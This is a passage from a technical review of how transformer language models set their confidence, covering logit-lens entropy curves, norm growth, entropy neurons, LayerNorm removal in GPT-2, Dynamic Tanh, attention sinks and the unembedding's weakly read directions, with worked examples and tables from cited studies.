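*Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2025) used the logit lens to compute the entropy after every layer in 12 models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 100 million to 9 billion parameters, and averaged the results over 32 generated tokens. The GPT models began with high entropy and gradually became more confident. The Llama models began with low entropy, rose to high entropy for many layers, and became confident again only near the end. Within each family, models of different depths had similar entropy curves when plotted against relative depth.

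Norm growth does not easily explain the Llama curve. Entropy in this family rises and then falls, whereas Csordás and colleagues saw the norm rise in a larger Llama model. If a longer vector always meant more confidence, or always meant less, entropy should move in only one direction as the norm rises.

The rise in entropy also seems to be useful. Ali and colleagues found that it usually means more candidates for the next token, counting as candidates the most probable tokens that together have a probability of 60%. Changes in entropy between layers had rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.88 with changes in the number of candidates. Skipping the one layer with the largest rise in entropy reduced the Llama models' accuracy on MMLU to chance. In most of the Gemma models they tested, skipping layers where entropy rose was also more harmful than skipping layers where it fell, but in one the reverse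 was true.

Whether norm growth can explain these results depends on whether the hidden state is normalized before it is multiplied by the output matrix. The paper's main formula omits normalization, so the entropies would depend directly on the norm. However, its published code applies the final LayerNorm before the multiplication. The curves presumably come from the code, in which case norm growth cannot have produced them.

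Csordás and colleagues also applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 70B and compared each layer's prediction with the final one. Around the middle of the model, the Kullback–Leibler divergence began to fall and the overlap in the top five tokens began to rise. At the same depth, the cosines change sign and the updates become much smaller relative to the stream. So the prediction takes shape mostly in layers that change the direction of the vector relatively little. Skipping these layers still affected the current prediction about as much as skipping earlier ones, but it hardly affected the predictions for later tokens.

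#### Entropy curves and wrong answers

In *TriLens*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such curves could be used to detect wrong answers. They applied the logit lens to the attention update, the MLP update and the residual stream at every layer, and recorded only the entropies. A small classifier then used these entropies to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The study covered Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on four question-answering tests.

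Entropy often fell steadily with depth for correct answers, but was more likely to rise again along the way for false ones. The classifier had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.94. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. Using only the average entropy of the model's final output gave an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.74.

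The normalization removes each vector's length before the entropy calculation, so the classifier had no direct access to any norm. Even a linear classifier that used only the residual stream's entropies averaged 0.81, which shows that direction carries a good deal of information about correctness. Yang and colleagues did not test whether adding the norms improved the score, so the norm may also carry some.

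The lens also gives an attention or MLP update the same entropy whatever its length, although a longer update changes the stream more. In addition, the models processed supplied answers instead of generating their own, so high entropy at a false answer could reflect a conflict between the text and the model's predictions rather than uncertainty about its own answer.

### Three ways to decode the same layer

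The logit lens divides h by the normalization scale of h itself. That is a choice, and there are two alternatives. We could divide h by the scale of the final residual vector x, which is a frozen scale in the sense used earlier, or we could leave out normalization altogether. In an RMSNorm model without a bias, with s for the scale, the three sets of logits are

own normalization: Wh / s(h)

frozen final scale: Wh / s(x)

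no normalization: Wh

Suppose the final logits for three tokens are 4, 2 and 0. The stream already has its final direction 24 layers before the end, and from then on it only grows, by 4.5% per layer. The final stream x is therefore 2.88 times as long as the stream at that earlier layer. We also need the scale of x to decode the earlier stream without normalization, so we set it to 10.

| Read-out | Logits 24 layers before the end | Top token's probability | Logits at the end | Top token's probability |
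|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own normalization | 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 |
| Frozen final scale | 1.39, 0.69, 0 | 0.572 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 |
| No normalization | 13.9, 6.9, 0 | 0.999 | 40, 20, 0 | almost 1 |

The vector points in the same direction in all three rows. With the model's own normalization, the prediction is already settled 24 layers before the end, so stopping there would give the same answer. With the frozen scale, confidence rises from 57% to 87% over those layers, and this rise comes entirely from the choice of read-out.

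Each read-out can still be useful. The frozen scale is appropriate for working out how much each layer contributed to the final logits, because the contributions add up exactly to the final result when every update is divided by the same number. They would not if each update had its own scale. But the running total up to a given layer is not the same as the confidence the model would have at that layer.

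Without normalization, the logits depend on an arbitrary overall scale. If the scale of x were 0.2, the final logits would be 0.8, 0.4 and 0, and the top token's probability would be only 47%. An ordinary model never uses these unnormalized logits. Like the frozen-scale logits, they become sharper as the stream grows, even when nothing else changes.

*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines collapse depth as the first layer at which a token's logit-lens entropy falls to a set threshold. This depth depends on the normalization, so studies that normalize differently could place the same decision at very different depths. In the example, the final entropy is 0.44. With a threshold of 0.5 and each layer's own normalization, the prediction has collapsed at least 24 layers before the end. With the frozen scale, the entropy 24 layers before the end is still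 0.96, and it crosses the threshold only two layers before the end.

### A rise in confidence needs a change of direction

Under the standard logit lens, norm growth alone cannot raise confidence in an RMSNorm or LayerNorm model. If the entropy falls between two layers, the direction of the stream must have changed. The part of the stream that the unembedding reads may have turned towards one token or become a larger share of the vector.

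The second possibility is easy to mistake for an effect of length. Suppose the stream has length 100 at 24 layers before the end, with a read part of length 50 and an ignored part of length 87. At the end, the stream has length 288, with a read part of 259 and an ignored part of 126. The read part points in the same direction throughout, and the final logits are again 4, 2 and 0.

The read part's share of the length has risen from 0.5 to 0.9. The earlier logits were therefore 2.22, 1.11 and 0, and the top token's probability has gone from 70% to 87%. The norm also rose, but confidence increased because the read part grew fivefold while the ignored part grew by less than half. A stream that stayed at length 100 while its read part went from 50 to 90 would give the same two predictions.

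Sun et al. and Csordás et al. measured the whole vector, so we can't tell from their results how the two shares change with depth. Measuring that change would require splitting the residual stream at each layer along the unembedding's singular directions, as Stolfo et al. did for the output vectors of single neurons.

### How far a later layer can turn the vector

Norm growth does affect confidence indirectly, because it limits how far later layers can turn the stream. In the earlier example, an update of length 20 at right angles to a stream of length 100 turned it by 11.3 degrees. Twenty-four layers later, when the stream has length 288, the same update turns it by only 4.0 degrees. To turn it by 11.3 degrees again, the update would need a length of 58.

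The difference in probability can be large. In the earlier example of a model with a width of 768, the logit gap between tokens A and B could be at most 27.7. Suppose the gap is now 1.5, which makes A's probability 82% if there are no other tokens, and the update turns the stream directly towards A. In the shorter stream, the gap rises to 6.9 and A's probability to 99.9%, compared with 3.4 and 97% in the longer one.

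Models differ in how much they compensate for this. In GPT-2 XL, the updates grow about as fast as the stream, so later layers keep most of their ability to change its direction. In Llama 3.1 70B, the updates fall behind from the middle layers onwards and partly catch up only in the last few. But as the second calculation shows, a turn of four degrees can change a prediction considerably if it is in the right direction.

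The same limit applies to entropy neurons. An update of length 20 can lengthen a stream of length 100 by at most 20%, which raises the temperature to at most 1.2. With a stream of length 288, the highest possible temperature is 1.07. This may be one reason GPT-2's entropy neurons, which are in the last layer, have such long output vectors.

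## What happens to confidence when normalization is removed

An entropy neuron lowers confidence by lengthening x, which raises the normalization scale and shrinks all the logits. If this account is right, the neuron should have no effect in a model that divides by a constant instead. Stolfo and colleagues froze the scale for single neurons in models that otherwise ran as usual. Removing the varying scale from a whole model is a more direct test, because all the uncertainty in the model's output must then come from some other mechanism, and we can measure how well that mechanism works.

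### Dividing by a constant

With a constant c in place of s, the logits of an RMSNorm model without a bias become

z = Wx / c ≈ Wu / c

Without normalization, the ignored part v no longer affects the logits, and the length of the read part u multiplies them directly, as the length of the feature vector does in an image classifier. The table repeats the earlier three-token example, with c equal to the scale of the starting vector.

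| Step | Logits, varying scale | Top probability | Logits, constant scale | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 |
| Add an ignored part | 2.83, 1.41, 0 | 0.768 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 |
| Double the read part | 3.58, 1.79, 0 | 0.837 | 8, 4, 0 | 0.982 |

Neurons that write into v should therefore stop affecting the output. The gap between two logits should also no longer have an upper bound, since u can have any length.

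### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

A trained model breaks if we replace all its normalization scales at once. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) avoided this in GPT-2 Small by removing the LayerNorms gradually while training the model on another 500 million tokens. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters).

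They kept each LayerNorm's mean subtraction, gain and bias, but replaced the individual vector's standard deviation with an average over many tokens, fixed at the moment of removal. They started with the LayerNorms before the MLPs, one layer at a time, then moved to those before the attention layers, and ended with the final normalization. The loss usually jumped after a removal, so they trained for a few steps before the next one. In GPT-2 Small, they removed the first LayerNorm at step 20 and the last at step 104 of 300. The whole run used about 157 million tokens, and the GPT-2 XL run used about 413 million.

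To keep training stable, they also added a penalty to the loss:

λ × average of (σ − σ̂)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the final residual vector at one position, and σ̂ is its average over ordinary positions. The penalty pushes all final vectors towards the same length, so it discourages the model from using the length of x to set confidence, which the architecture now allows.

### The cost in loss

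Fine-tuning changes a model even if its LayerNorms stay, so Baroni and colleagues also fine-tuned a control that kept LayerNorm, using the same number of steps. They fine-tuned on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and tested on the Pile, a broader collection. The table gives the loss on the Pile, excluding sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | Difference between the last two |
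|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | 0.065 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | 0.063 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | 0.009 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | 0.017 |

A difference of 0.065 means the model without LayerNorm gives the right token about 6% less probability on geometric average. In the two larger models, the reduction is less than 2%. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap, so LayerNorm seems to bring a small but lasting benefit.

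Baroni and colleagues first concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The ICLR 2026 version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that the tested models can perform comparably without it. This narrower claim fits the evidence better, since all the models belong to one family from 2019.

### Entropy neurons without a varying scale

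Baroni and colleagues then looked for entropy neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium by dividing the norm of each neuron's output vector by its logit variance. The same three neurons (1083, 1108 and 3144) had the highest ratios in the original model, the control and the model without LayerNorm. The researchers replaced each of these neurons' activations with its average on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens.

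In the original model, replacing any one of the three neurons raised the loss, and neuron 3144 had the largest effect. Replacing all three together lowered entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. The effects were smaller in the control. In the model without LayerNorm, neither entropy nor loss changed measurably.

This last result follows almost entirely from the math, because a last-layer neuron that writes into the effective null space cannot change the probabilities when the scale is constant. The experiment also shows that the neurons' remaining direct effect on the logits is negligible and that fine-tuning did not repurpose them.

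The neurons kept their large output weights, but those weights may no longer have served a purpose. At the settings for GPT-2 Medium, the usual form of weight decay would shrink an unused weight by at most 0.3% over 500 steps.

The weaker effect in the control is harder to explain. Fine-tuning made its effective null space slightly smaller, and Baroni and colleagues tentatively suggest that the neurons may therefore write a little more into directions that the unembedding reads. The results for GPT-2 XL are also unclear. According to an appendix, replacing its top three neurons increased confidence, unlike in the smaller models. But entropy fell in GPT-2 Medium, which means that its confidence increased too.

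The varying scale also affects estimates of how much other parts of the model contribute. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues estimated the contribution to the correct token's logit with a frozen scale. They then measured the true effect by removing the head's output and letting the scale change. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average true effect in the original model, 58% in the control, and zero without LayerNorm. These percentages don't measure how much the probabilities would change. If all the logits share a large offset, a tiny change in scale can shift each of them a lot while barely changing the differences between them.

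### Entropy and calibration

The GPT-2 models without LayerNorm were overconfident compared with the originals. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The expected calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, but the confidence interval beside it runs from 0.018 to 0.020.)

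These figures combine the effects of removing LayerNorm and fine-tuning. For GPT-2 XL, Baroni and colleagues also report results for the control, which lets us separate the two.

| GPT-2 XL | Loss | Entropy | Loss minus entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.542 | 2.396 | 0.146 | 0.022 |
| Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | 2.540 | 2.358 | 0.182 | 0.022 |
| Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | 2.568 | 2.381 | 0.187 | 0.025 |

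A perfectly calibrated model's average loss equals its average entropy, so loss minus entropy is a rough measure of overconfidence. By this measure, fine-tuning accounts for most of the increase in overconfidence in GPT-2 XL. The model without LayerNorm has slightly higher entropy than the control, although its calibration error is a little worse.

In GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues tried to reproduce the overconfidence by disabling the top three neurons in the control. This brought the control's average entropy to about 2.785, the same as in the model without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06. Disabling three neurons can therefore account for the lower average entropy in GPT-2 Small, but not for the worse predictions. The matching averages also don't show that the two models were uncertain about the same tokens.

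Another possible cause is that without normalization, the attention and MLP layers receive inputs that vary more in size and may represent uncertainty less well. In their conference slides, Baroni, Khara and colleagues still list the cause of the overconfidence as an open question.

### Losses in the millions

Without a ceiling on the logits, GPT-2 XL can also have extremely high loss on a few unusual sequences. On the unfiltered Pile, its mean loss was 2.44 in the original model and 130 without LayerNorm, although the median rose only from 1.01 to 1.09. Three of the 10,000 sequences caused almost all of the difference in the mean. Each contained characters or combinations of characters that do not occur in OpenWebText, such as a tab directly after a line break. The loss on some later tokens reached hundreds of thousands, and in the worst case 5 million.

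In GPT-2, a token's loss can exceed the gap between its logit and the highest logit by at most 10.8, the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size. A loss of one million therefore requires a logit gap of about one million. Since the unembedding is fixed, only an extremely long final vector can produce such a gap. The final normalization would have prevented that vector's length from affecting the logits. These models also lacked their other LayerNorms, so each layer could further enlarge the previous layer's output.

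So the norm affects the logits once the scale is constant. In these three sequences, it made the model extremely confident in wrong predictions.

### First-position vectors

In ordinary GPT-2 models, the vector at the first position of a text is far longer than the others. In GPT-2 Medium, attention in layer 3 increases its length from about 500 to 3,600. In the model without LayerNorm, its length stays between about 300 and 500 in every layer, similar to the lengths at other positions. Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in experiments without the penalty on uneven lengths.

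The constant divisor is a likely reason. LayerNorm rescales even a very long vector to the standard size before it enters a layer, but with a constant divisor, a vector seven times as long would give the layer an input seven times as large. The share of attention heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55% to 45%, so most of this behaviour does not depend on the extreme length.

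### Useful but dispensable

GPT-2 evidently does not need a separate scale for every token. The rescaling may have been useful but unnecessary, or the fine-tuned models may achieve the same effect in another way.

The data fit the first explanation better. A complete replacement should have closed the loss gap with enough training and restored calibration, but neither happened. Disabling the top three neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium also changed its loss by only about 0.003, whereas the model without LayerNorm had a loss 0.063 higher than its control. Most of that gap must come from something else.

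A partial replacement is still possible. If the total length of x is fixed, a model can lower its confidence by enlarging v at the expense of u. It can also move x towards common words, as in the uncertainty direction that larry-dial found. Testing for such a replacement would require comparing how u and v vary between confident and uncertain positions before and after normalization is removed.

### What training does with a free norm

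Kanavalau and colleagues removed normalization during training instead of afterwards. They trained models of 1 to 30 million parameters on simple stories and gradually turned the RMSNorm layers into fixed rescalings. The loss ended 0.7% to 1.5% above that of ordinary models when they kept the final normalization, but the logits grew rapidly if they removed it too.

As in image classifiers without normalization, the final vector grows because a longer vector lowers the loss on predictions that are already correct. Kanavalau and colleagues call this logit chasing. A language model often predicts the wrong token, so its mistakes should eventually limit the vector's growth.

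A penalty that held the scale of each final vector near a fixed target suppressed most of the growth. With this penalty, models without any normalization ended with a loss 0.8% to 1.8% above the ordinary loss, excluding one failed run. Similarly, an early version of Baroni and colleagues' method, which had no penalty, worked for GPT-2 Small but not for the larger models. In both studies, models without normalization worked more reliably when something else kept the norm nearly constant.

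### Dynamic Tanh

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, trained models that never had normalization layers. They replaced each one, including the final normalization, with Dynamic Tanh:

DyT(x) = γ ⊙ tanh(αx) + β

The tanh function is nearly linear around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. Each layer learns one number α, which is the same for all tokens.

Dynamic Tanh came from plotting LayerNorm's outputs against its inputs in image and speech models. For a single token, the points lie on a straight line with slope 1/s, where s is the token's standard deviation. In deeper layers, the lines for many tokens together form an S-shaped curve like tanh. Dynamic Tanh imitates this curve but drops the per-token slope, the quantity that an entropy neuron changes.

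The norm of x can therefore reach the logits. With α = 0.1, the vector (1, 2, 3, 6) becomes (0.10, 0.20, 0.29, 0.54) before gain and bias. Doubling the input gives (0.20, 0.38, 0.54, 0.83), which is 66% longer. The smallest entry nearly doubles while the largest grows by 55%, so the direction changes too. A longer x will often sharpen the distribution, but it can also change the token ranking, which changing the temperature cannot do.

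The tanh still limits the logit gap, because no entry of its output can exceed 1 in size. The output's length is therefore at most √d, the length that RMSNorm gives every vector. Apart from the fixed bias, the largest possible logit gap is then no larger than in an RMSNorm model with the same gain and unembedding.

Entropy neurons could not work with Dynamic Tanh as they do in GPT-2, because Dynamic Tanh has no denominator shared across coordinates. A large value in one coordinate leaves the others unchanged. If v has a large norm and is spread over many coordinates, it could push them towards the flat ends of the tanh curve and weaken u there, but by different amounts in different coordinates.

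Zhu and colleagues trained Llama models of four sizes on 200 billion tokens each.

| Model size | Loss, RMSNorm | Loss, Dynamic Tanh | Average task score, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1.59 | 1.60 | 0.513 |
| 13B | 1.53 | 1.54 | 0.529 |
| 34B | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.536 |
| 70B | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0.549 |

The Dynamic Tanh versions needed an extra learned multiplier after the embedding and different starting values for α. These results are stronger evidence than the GPT-2 results that a language model can predict well without a separate scale for each token. But loss and task scores do not show whether the models were equally well calibrated.

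Two later papers propose alternatives to Dynamic Tanh. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives Dynamic Tanh from RMSNorm and proposes a related function that treats extreme values more like normalization does. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) introduces Derf, another S-shaped function, and reports better results than LayerNorm, RMSNorm and Dynamic Tanh on images, speech and DNA. Both functions act on each entry separately, so they too let the norm of x affect the output.

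### Rescaling without a long vector

A model can also explicitly rescale its normalized vectors. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) describes GatedNorm, which keeps RMSNorm and multiplies each entry of its output by a learned gate between 0 and 1. The gate depends on the normalized vector, so the norm of x still cannot affect the logits. But a gate after the final normalization could lower confidence without a long v, by shrinking all the entries when the direction of x indicates uncertainty. GatedNorm is meant to reduce extreme values, so its use as a temperature is only a possibility.

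### nGPT's learned logit scale

In *nGPT*, the norm of the residual stream cannot affect the logits, because the model rescales the stream to length 1 after every attention and MLP update. It therefore needs no final normalization.

The model multiplies its cosines by learned multipliers, s_z, to get logits, and the average of these multipliers largely determines the temperature. Loshchilov and colleagues tried a single multiplier for all tokens, with the model's other scaling factors fixed, and accuracy fell only slightly. If the top token has a cosine of 1 and all the others have a cosine of 0, s_z must be about 13 for the top token to reach a probability of 90% with GPT-2's vocabulary.

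The multipliers do not vary with the input, but confidence could still differ between positions if part of the stream has little effect on the logits. When an update adds to that part, rescaling the stream to length 1 shrinks the part that does affect the logits, just as the final normalization does in GPT-2. A constant norm therefore does not rule out entropy neurons, as long as the output embeddings have an effective null space for them to write to.

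## What else the ignored directions are used for

A model can lower its confidence by lengthening v only if the unembedding ignores some directions, but the model may keep those directions for other reasons. Every attention and MLP layer also reads a normalized copy of the residual stream through its own matrices, so a direction that hardly affects the logits can still carry information between layers.

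### Attention sinks

An attention head scores the current token and all earlier ones, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. The head then copies information from each token in proportion to its weight. Because the weights must sum to one, a head can't attend to nothing. Many heads have learned to attend to the first token when no token is relevant, which makes the first token an attention sink.

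If a head looks back over 100 tokens and gives the first a score 10 higher than each of the others, the first token gets 99.6% of the weight. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* notes that the vectors heads copy from such tokens, called sinks, are short, so the head adds very little to the stream.

For this to work, attention heads must recognize the first token's vector easily, and what they copy from it should not favour any particular next word. Directions that the unembedding ignores are well suited to this.

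### Filtering the residual stream by bands

Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, found that Llama 2 uses the ignored directions this way. Cancedda sorted the unembedding's singular directions from largest to smallest singular value and divided them into 20 equal bands. In the 13B model, which has a width of 5,120, each band contains 256 directions. The last band, which the unembedding amplifies least, is the "dark" band.

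A spectral filter keeps some bands of a vector and deletes the others. Cancedda applied such filters to the output of one MLP at a time, or to the whole residual stream after a given layer, and measured the loss on 405 English prompts. When Cancedda filtered the MLP in layer 3 of the 13B model (counting from zero), the loss stayed high until the filter kept the dark band, which suggests that the band contains more than noise.

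That MLP writes a very long vector at the first position, almost entirely in the dark band. The vector stays there through most of the network and acts as the sink. In the last few layers, the model erases it and writes a prediction for the first word of the text in its place.

To confirm that the first position was responsible, Cancedda swapped the filtered components between texts instead of deleting them. This changed every position except the first, because all texts begin with the same start marker. Restoring the dark band no longer produced a sudden drop in loss. The drop returned when Cancedda filtered only the first position.

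The model could also do without many other directions as long as the attention sink survived. Deleting 25% of the directions after layer 12 while keeping the dark band raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74, so the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell by about 24%. Cancedda concluded that the dark band's primary function is to enable attention sinks.

### Massive activations

The sink's length comes from a few coordinates with extreme values, which researchers call massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced them through Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026). One or two early layers add the extreme values, which stay in the stream until late layers add nearly equal values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 13B, the values first appear in the MLP that Cancedda identified.

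Other recent work also finds that the onset is sudden. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that it happens within a single layer, after which the vector's direction stays stable. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that one coordinate of an MLP's input determines whether the extreme values appear.

Normalization makes vectors dominated by the same large entry nearly identical. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries, one equal to 3,800 and the rest about 1. RMSNorm turns the large entry into 64 and the others into about 0.017, so almost nothing specific to the token remains. Attention heads can learn to recognize this nearly constant vector.

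However, attention sinks don't require massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how common sinks are.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm after each layer | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
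| Dynamic Tanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention heads of dimension 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |

Changing the normalization removed most of the extreme values, but the sinks remained and the models predicted equally well. Heads with only 8 dimensions formed few sinks, probably because that was too few dimensions to separate the sink from other tokens.

Massive activations may also act like a temperature. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) links them to coordinates that the layers' input matrices largely ignore. Such a coordinate can still raise a layer's normalization scale, which shrinks the layer's other inputs. Entropy neurons have the same effect at the output. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* argues that models use extreme values for this kind of rescaling and then suppress them with small RMSNorm gains. It also reports that removing normalization harms performance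 or stability, but the Dynamic Tanh model in the table did no worse than the ordinary one.

### Long vectors and confidence at a sink

At the first position, a huge norm in the middle layers is almost useless as a signal of confidence, because it appears for almost any token. In the seven models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues checked, more than 98% of tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, but they rarely did so later in a text. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. This map pushes almost any token towards the direction that triggers the extreme values.

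The late layers also cancel the extreme values before the final normalization, so those values don't set the temperature there. If we count attention and MLP layers separately, the cancellation happens at layer 62 of 64 in Llama 2 7B, and at layers 70 and 72 of 72 in Qwen3 8B.

Zhang and colleagues correlated final entropy with the norm in the last quarter of the layers, where massive activations are mostly still present. Full stops and line breaks can have massive activations, and the word that follows is often hard to predict. Enough of these tokens in the sample could contribute to a positive correlation between norm and entropy even if the norm had no effect on the output. Excluding tokens with massive activations would show how much of the correlation they explain.

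### Using the context

Cancedda's swaps hardly affected the average loss, but they might have harmed abilities that matter for only a few tokens. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) identifies one such ability: using information from the context.

Researchers gave two models 128 sequences of 64 random tokens, each followed by an exact repetition. In four neighbouring layers at a time, they replaced each vector's dark component, the part in the ignored directions, with one from another sequence. They left the first token unchanged and restored each vector's original norm. In Qwen3-8B, this lowered copying accuracy by as much as 95%. A control that changed directions from the middle of the singular-value range raised the loss on ordinary text by the same amount but left copying largely intact.

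A second experiment shuffled the dark components between positions within natural texts, in layers 20 to 23. NQ-Swap and ConflictQA contain passages that contradict known facts, and the target answer is the one in the passage. Cities contains factual questions without a passage. The table shows the share of examples in which the model preferred the target answer.

| Model | Test | Unchanged | Middle directions shuffled | Dark directions shuffled |
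|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | NQ-Swap | 88% | 81% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | ConflictQA | 98% | 99% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | Cities | 100% | 83% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | NQ-Swap | 83% | 87% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ConflictQA | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Cities | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Shuffling the dark directions mainly reduced the models' use of the passage, although the effect was much weaker in Llama. The researchers restored the norm, so a change in the normalization scale at those layers cannot explain the effect. Increasing the dark component's share of the vector made both models rely more on the passage, though in Llama only up to a point.

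Kuleshova and colleagues therefore use ‖v‖/‖x‖, where v is the dark component, to detect claims that the source text does not support. Alone, this ratio reached an AUROC of up to 0.77. In the temperature view, a high ratio means low confidence. As a sign of context use, the ratio works best about 80% of the way through the model and gets worse near the last layer, whereas the temperature depends on the ratio after the last layer.

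### Directions that are not fully ignored

The dark band is also much wider than the space in which researchers first found entropy neurons. In a model of width 4,096, it has 205 directions, some of which still affect the logits, while Stolfo and colleagues used only 40 for Llama 2 7B.

Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested the bottom 5% of these directions in ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models. Xu replaced the final residual vector's component along them with its average and kept the scale frozen. This changed the top token in 25% to 48% of texts, compared with 10% to 29% for random changes of the same length, even though it moved the logits as a whole less.

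A direction with a small singular value can still decide a prediction, because a singular value measures how much a direction moves the logits of the entire vocabulary. If "cup" and "glass" are almost equally likely to come next, a direction that slightly raises one's logit and lowers the other's can change which is predicted, even if it doesn't change the other 50,000 logits. Xu found that the two leading candidates differ unusually strongly along the directions with the smallest singular values.

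The direction v, as defined by the bottom 5%, does not act purely as a temperature. Xu found singular values close to zero only in the Qwen models, two in Qwen3-8B and three in Qwen3-1.7B, and they come from coordinates where the final normalization has a gain close to zero. In Qwen3-8B, those two directions accounted for 43% of the squared length of the change Xu made, so the vector varies a lot along them from text to text. These directions could control the temperature with hardly any side effects, but Xu did not test whether the model uses them for that.

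Xu found no such directions in Pythia. This may help explain why only 30% to 40% of the effect of Pythia's entropy neurons depended on the scale.

### The context-copying study

The induction experiments in GPT-2 Small showed that entropy neurons also respond to repetition. Tighidet and colleagues asked whether these neurons suppress copying when the context contradicts what a model has memorized. A typical prompt is "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can continue with the context answer (Italy), the memorized answer (France) or neither. For each fact, the researchers chose the three false answers to which the model gave the lowest probability.

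In five models, the researchers selected neurons with low logit variance and a large share in the effective null space. They defined this space as the bottom 2.3% of directions (5.2% in GPT-2). The selected neurons made up 0.07% to 0.2% of the last layer.

They then replaced each neuron's activation with its average over the prompts and recorded which answers changed. As a control, they did the same with 100 random sets of neurons of the same size. The table gives the share of all answers that changed, then the shares of "neither" answers and of memorized answers that became context answers. Averages for the random sets are in brackets.

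| Model | All answers changed | Neither to context | Memory to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.1% | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.5% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

The entropy neurons changed more answers than 91% to 99% of the random sets did, so they seem to matter more than ordinary neurons. But at least 99% of the answers stayed the same in every model.

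Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress context copying. Most of the support comes from answers that were neither memorized nor in the context. Switches from memory to context are a more direct test of the conflict between the two. Removing entropy neurons caused more of these switches than removing random neurons in only two of the five models, Mistral 7B and, barely, Phi-1.5. In the other three, removing random neurons caused more.

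Llama 3 8B has the highest figure in the table, 6.2%, but it applies only to "neither" answers. These must have been rare, because only 0.5% of all answers changed. Of the far more numerous context answers, 0.4% became memorized ones. Together, the published rates imply that removing the neurons moved more of Llama's answers away from the context than towards it.

### What a temperature could explain

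The models used greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. Temperature doesn't change which token is most probable, so if the neurons had acted only as a temperature, removing them would not have changed any answers.

In GPT-2, the LayerNorm bias could explain some of the switches, because it can change the ranking when the scale changes. Llama and Mistral use RMSNorm without a bias, so the neurons must have changed those models' logits directly. These changes could have been small if the top two answers were almost tied. The study does not report how close the switched answers were.

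Larger interventions support the same conclusion. When the researchers set Llama's selected neurons to three standard deviations above their averages (or to their maximum, if that was lower), 99.5% of the answers changed. Flattening the distribution could not change the answers under greedy decoding. With such strong activations, even a weak direct effect of v on the logits can change which token scores highest.

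Temperature can change the text if the model samples its next token instead of always choosing the most likely one. Suppose the context answer has a probability of 60%, the memorized answer 30% and a third answer 10%, and that entropy neurons are raising the temperature by 20%. Removing them changes the probabilities to 64%, 28% and 8%, so the model copies from the context more often. If the memorized answer had started at 60%, removing the neurons would have made copying rarer. Entropy neurons could therefore reduce copying in sampled text when the model already favours the copied answer. Repeating the study with sampling, with and without a frozen scale, would test this.

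### Kept for temperature or borrowed from attention

Llama 2 7B uses its weakly read directions for both attention sinks and entropy neurons. The two uses need not conflict, because the sink is mainly at the first position and the model erases it before the output. A model might have kept these directions for attention and then learned to use them for temperature too.

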